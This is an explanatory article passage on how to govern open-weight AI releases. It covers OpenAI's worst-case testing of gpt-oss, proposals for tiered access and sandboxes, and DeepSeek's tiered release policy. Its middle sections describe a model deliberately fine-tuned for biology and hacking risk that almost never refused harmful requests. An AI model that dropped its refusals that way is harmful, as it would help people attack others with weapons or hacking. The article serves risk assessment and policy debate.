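The government should want fewer open-weight models if they are mainly a security threat, but more from American companies if they are mainly a commercial challenge. Restricting only American developers would leave the Chinese models online.

China hasn't settled the question either. Webster points out that in a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called both for encouraging open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable. An agreement between the two countries would do more to counter the unilateralist's curse than anything either could do alone.

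### Worst-case tests

If criminals can modify a model, its developer should test what it could do once modified. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss, its two open-weight models, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of OpenAI's attempt to make the larger model as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking.

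The modified model almost never refused harmful requests. Overall it was less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below "high" in both areas, and it was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It was slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model did not reach the "high" level.

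If anything, the comparison with other open models overstated the relative danger of gpt-oss, because OpenAI had modified only gpt-oss to make it more dangerous. The comparison with o3 is less reassuring. On outside tests of biological knowledge, the modified model performed about as well as o3, which had already matched a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test used in the 2025 expert forecast. A model can therefore be below a company's threshold and still be capable enough to worry biosecurity experts.

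Worst-case tests also can't measure the effect of techniques that nobody has invented yet, so a developer can require a margin. If the modified bank model robbed the simulated bank in 0.8% of attempts, it would pass a threshold of 1%. But a company that expected later techniques to triple the success rate should publish the model only if the tested rate was below about 0.33%.

Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. Greenblatt wants companies that publish capable models to remove virology from the training data. OpenAI roughly halved the biological material from several sources in gpt-oss's training data, but the model did about as well in biology as a similar one trained without that reduction. Removing nearly all of the material might work better. In late 2026 the Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent announced that they would reduce the hacking abilities of their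 advanced models to make open releases safer. That will be difficult without making the models worse at programming.

### Tiers between open and closed

The Centre for Future Generations proposes several levels of access, with more dangerous models getting less openness:

- Most models would remain open to everyone.
- For models above a safety threshold that are valuable to science, only vetted researchers could download the weights, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank vet the people who use their records.
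- Other researchers could experiment with a model in a controlled environment, or "sandbox", without getting the weights.
- Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these.

The sandbox is the most promising idea for research because it could provide much of what Greenblatt wants from open weights while still letting the developer withdraw access. Vetted downloads are riskier because a single leak makes the model public, as happened with Meta's LLaMA, so a developer should use them only for models whose full release would be harmful but tolerable.

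### DeepSeek's policy

DeepSeek set out rules of this kind on 3 December 2026. The policy requires separate approval for hosting a model and for publishing its weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The company would compare each model with the best ones already available and give it separate ratings for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

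| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety tests |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Analysis against the company's "red lines", measures to reduce the risk, and approval by its ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | As for L2, plus a documented margin of safety between the remaining risk and the red lines |

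Rating each area separately is sensible because a model with mediocre overall scores could still be unusually good at hacking. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek would also test every candidate without the filters it uses on its hosted service, since people who download the weights don't get them.

The policy gives no figure for the red lines or the margin. For example, a company might set its red line at a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a major attack and, knowing that its estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, publish a model only if its estimate was below 1 in 10,000. DeepSeek leaves the red lines and the margin to expert judgement and doesn't promise to publish the full analysis. Its ethics committee has at least seven members from the company's own teams, including management and product, and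 brings in outside experts only when it sees a need.

A model's tier also depends on which other models are available. If a rival published a stronger hacking model, a DeepSeek model could drop from L2 to L1 without becoming any less dangerous. Like other comparisons between rivals, this one could let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone, as the unilateralist's curse predicts.

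It is unclear whether the policy is in force. Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), which relied on copies that readers had saved, reports that DeepSeek had removed the document from its website by 4 December, the day after publishing it. ChinaTechNews still described the rules as current on 5 December. DeepSeek may be revising the policy, may have published it too early, or may have changed its mind. The next evidence will be whether DeepSeek releases its future models with the statement of risks and reasons for publication that the policy promised.
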